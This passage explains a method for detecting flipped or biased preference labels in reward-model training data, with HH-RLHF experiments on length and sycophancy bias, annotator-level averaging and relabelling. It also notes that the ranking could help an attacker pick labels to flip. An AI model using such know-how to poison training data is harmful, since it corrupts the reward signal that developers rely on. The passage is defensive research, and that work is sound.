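The choice of trusted pairs determines which bias the method finds. Min and colleagues looked for a preference for length by using pairs in which a short, helpful answer won. A developer investigating a preference for Tarn could use pairs in which the matched answer without the name wins. Training pairs that push the reward model towards Tarn should then have high scores.

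The researchers tested the method on 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. They flipped 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers in one experiment, and 4.2% to favour sycophantic answers in another. The method scored a randomly chosen flipped label higher than a randomly chosen clean one 80% of the time for length and 71% of the time for sycophancy. For other statistical detectors, the figure was about 60%.

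Fifty trusted pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With trusted pairs from another dataset, the result fell to 62%. For 100,000 training pairs, preparation took about 11 hours and the final calculation about a minute and a half.

Removing every flagged label would discard good data. In the check of 100 suspicious labels from the original dataset, people judged 38 to be correct and 15 to be ties. *SAFER* instead ranks pairs by features inside the reward model, which may show more clearly what is wrong with them. Its ranking can help a developer clean the data or an attacker choose which labels to flip.

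Min and colleagues looked for individual biased labels, but averaging the scores for each annotator could make a weak signal much clearer. If the scores of clean and biased labels follow bell curves of equal width, an 80% detection figure puts the biased ones about 1.2 standard deviations higher. An annotator with 30 biased labels out of 100 would average 0.36 standard deviations above normal. Chance moves an average of 100 labels by only about 0.1 standard deviations, so this annotator should stand out clearly even though many individual labels don't.

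Honest annotators have different tastes, so an unusual average justifies looking more closely but not accusing anyone. It may also be a reason to help the annotator. In another experiment, Min and colleagues simulated an expert who had labelled 432 pairs and a less skilled annotator who had labelled 8,218. They used influence scores to find which of the annotator's labels conflicted with the expert's priorities. Adjusting the annotator's priorities accordingly raised agreement with the expert by 15.8%.

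Such guidance would have no effect on an attacker. A developer who doesn't know whether an annotator is an attacker can ask several other people to relabel a sample of the suspicious pairs, then replace the labels that most of them reject.
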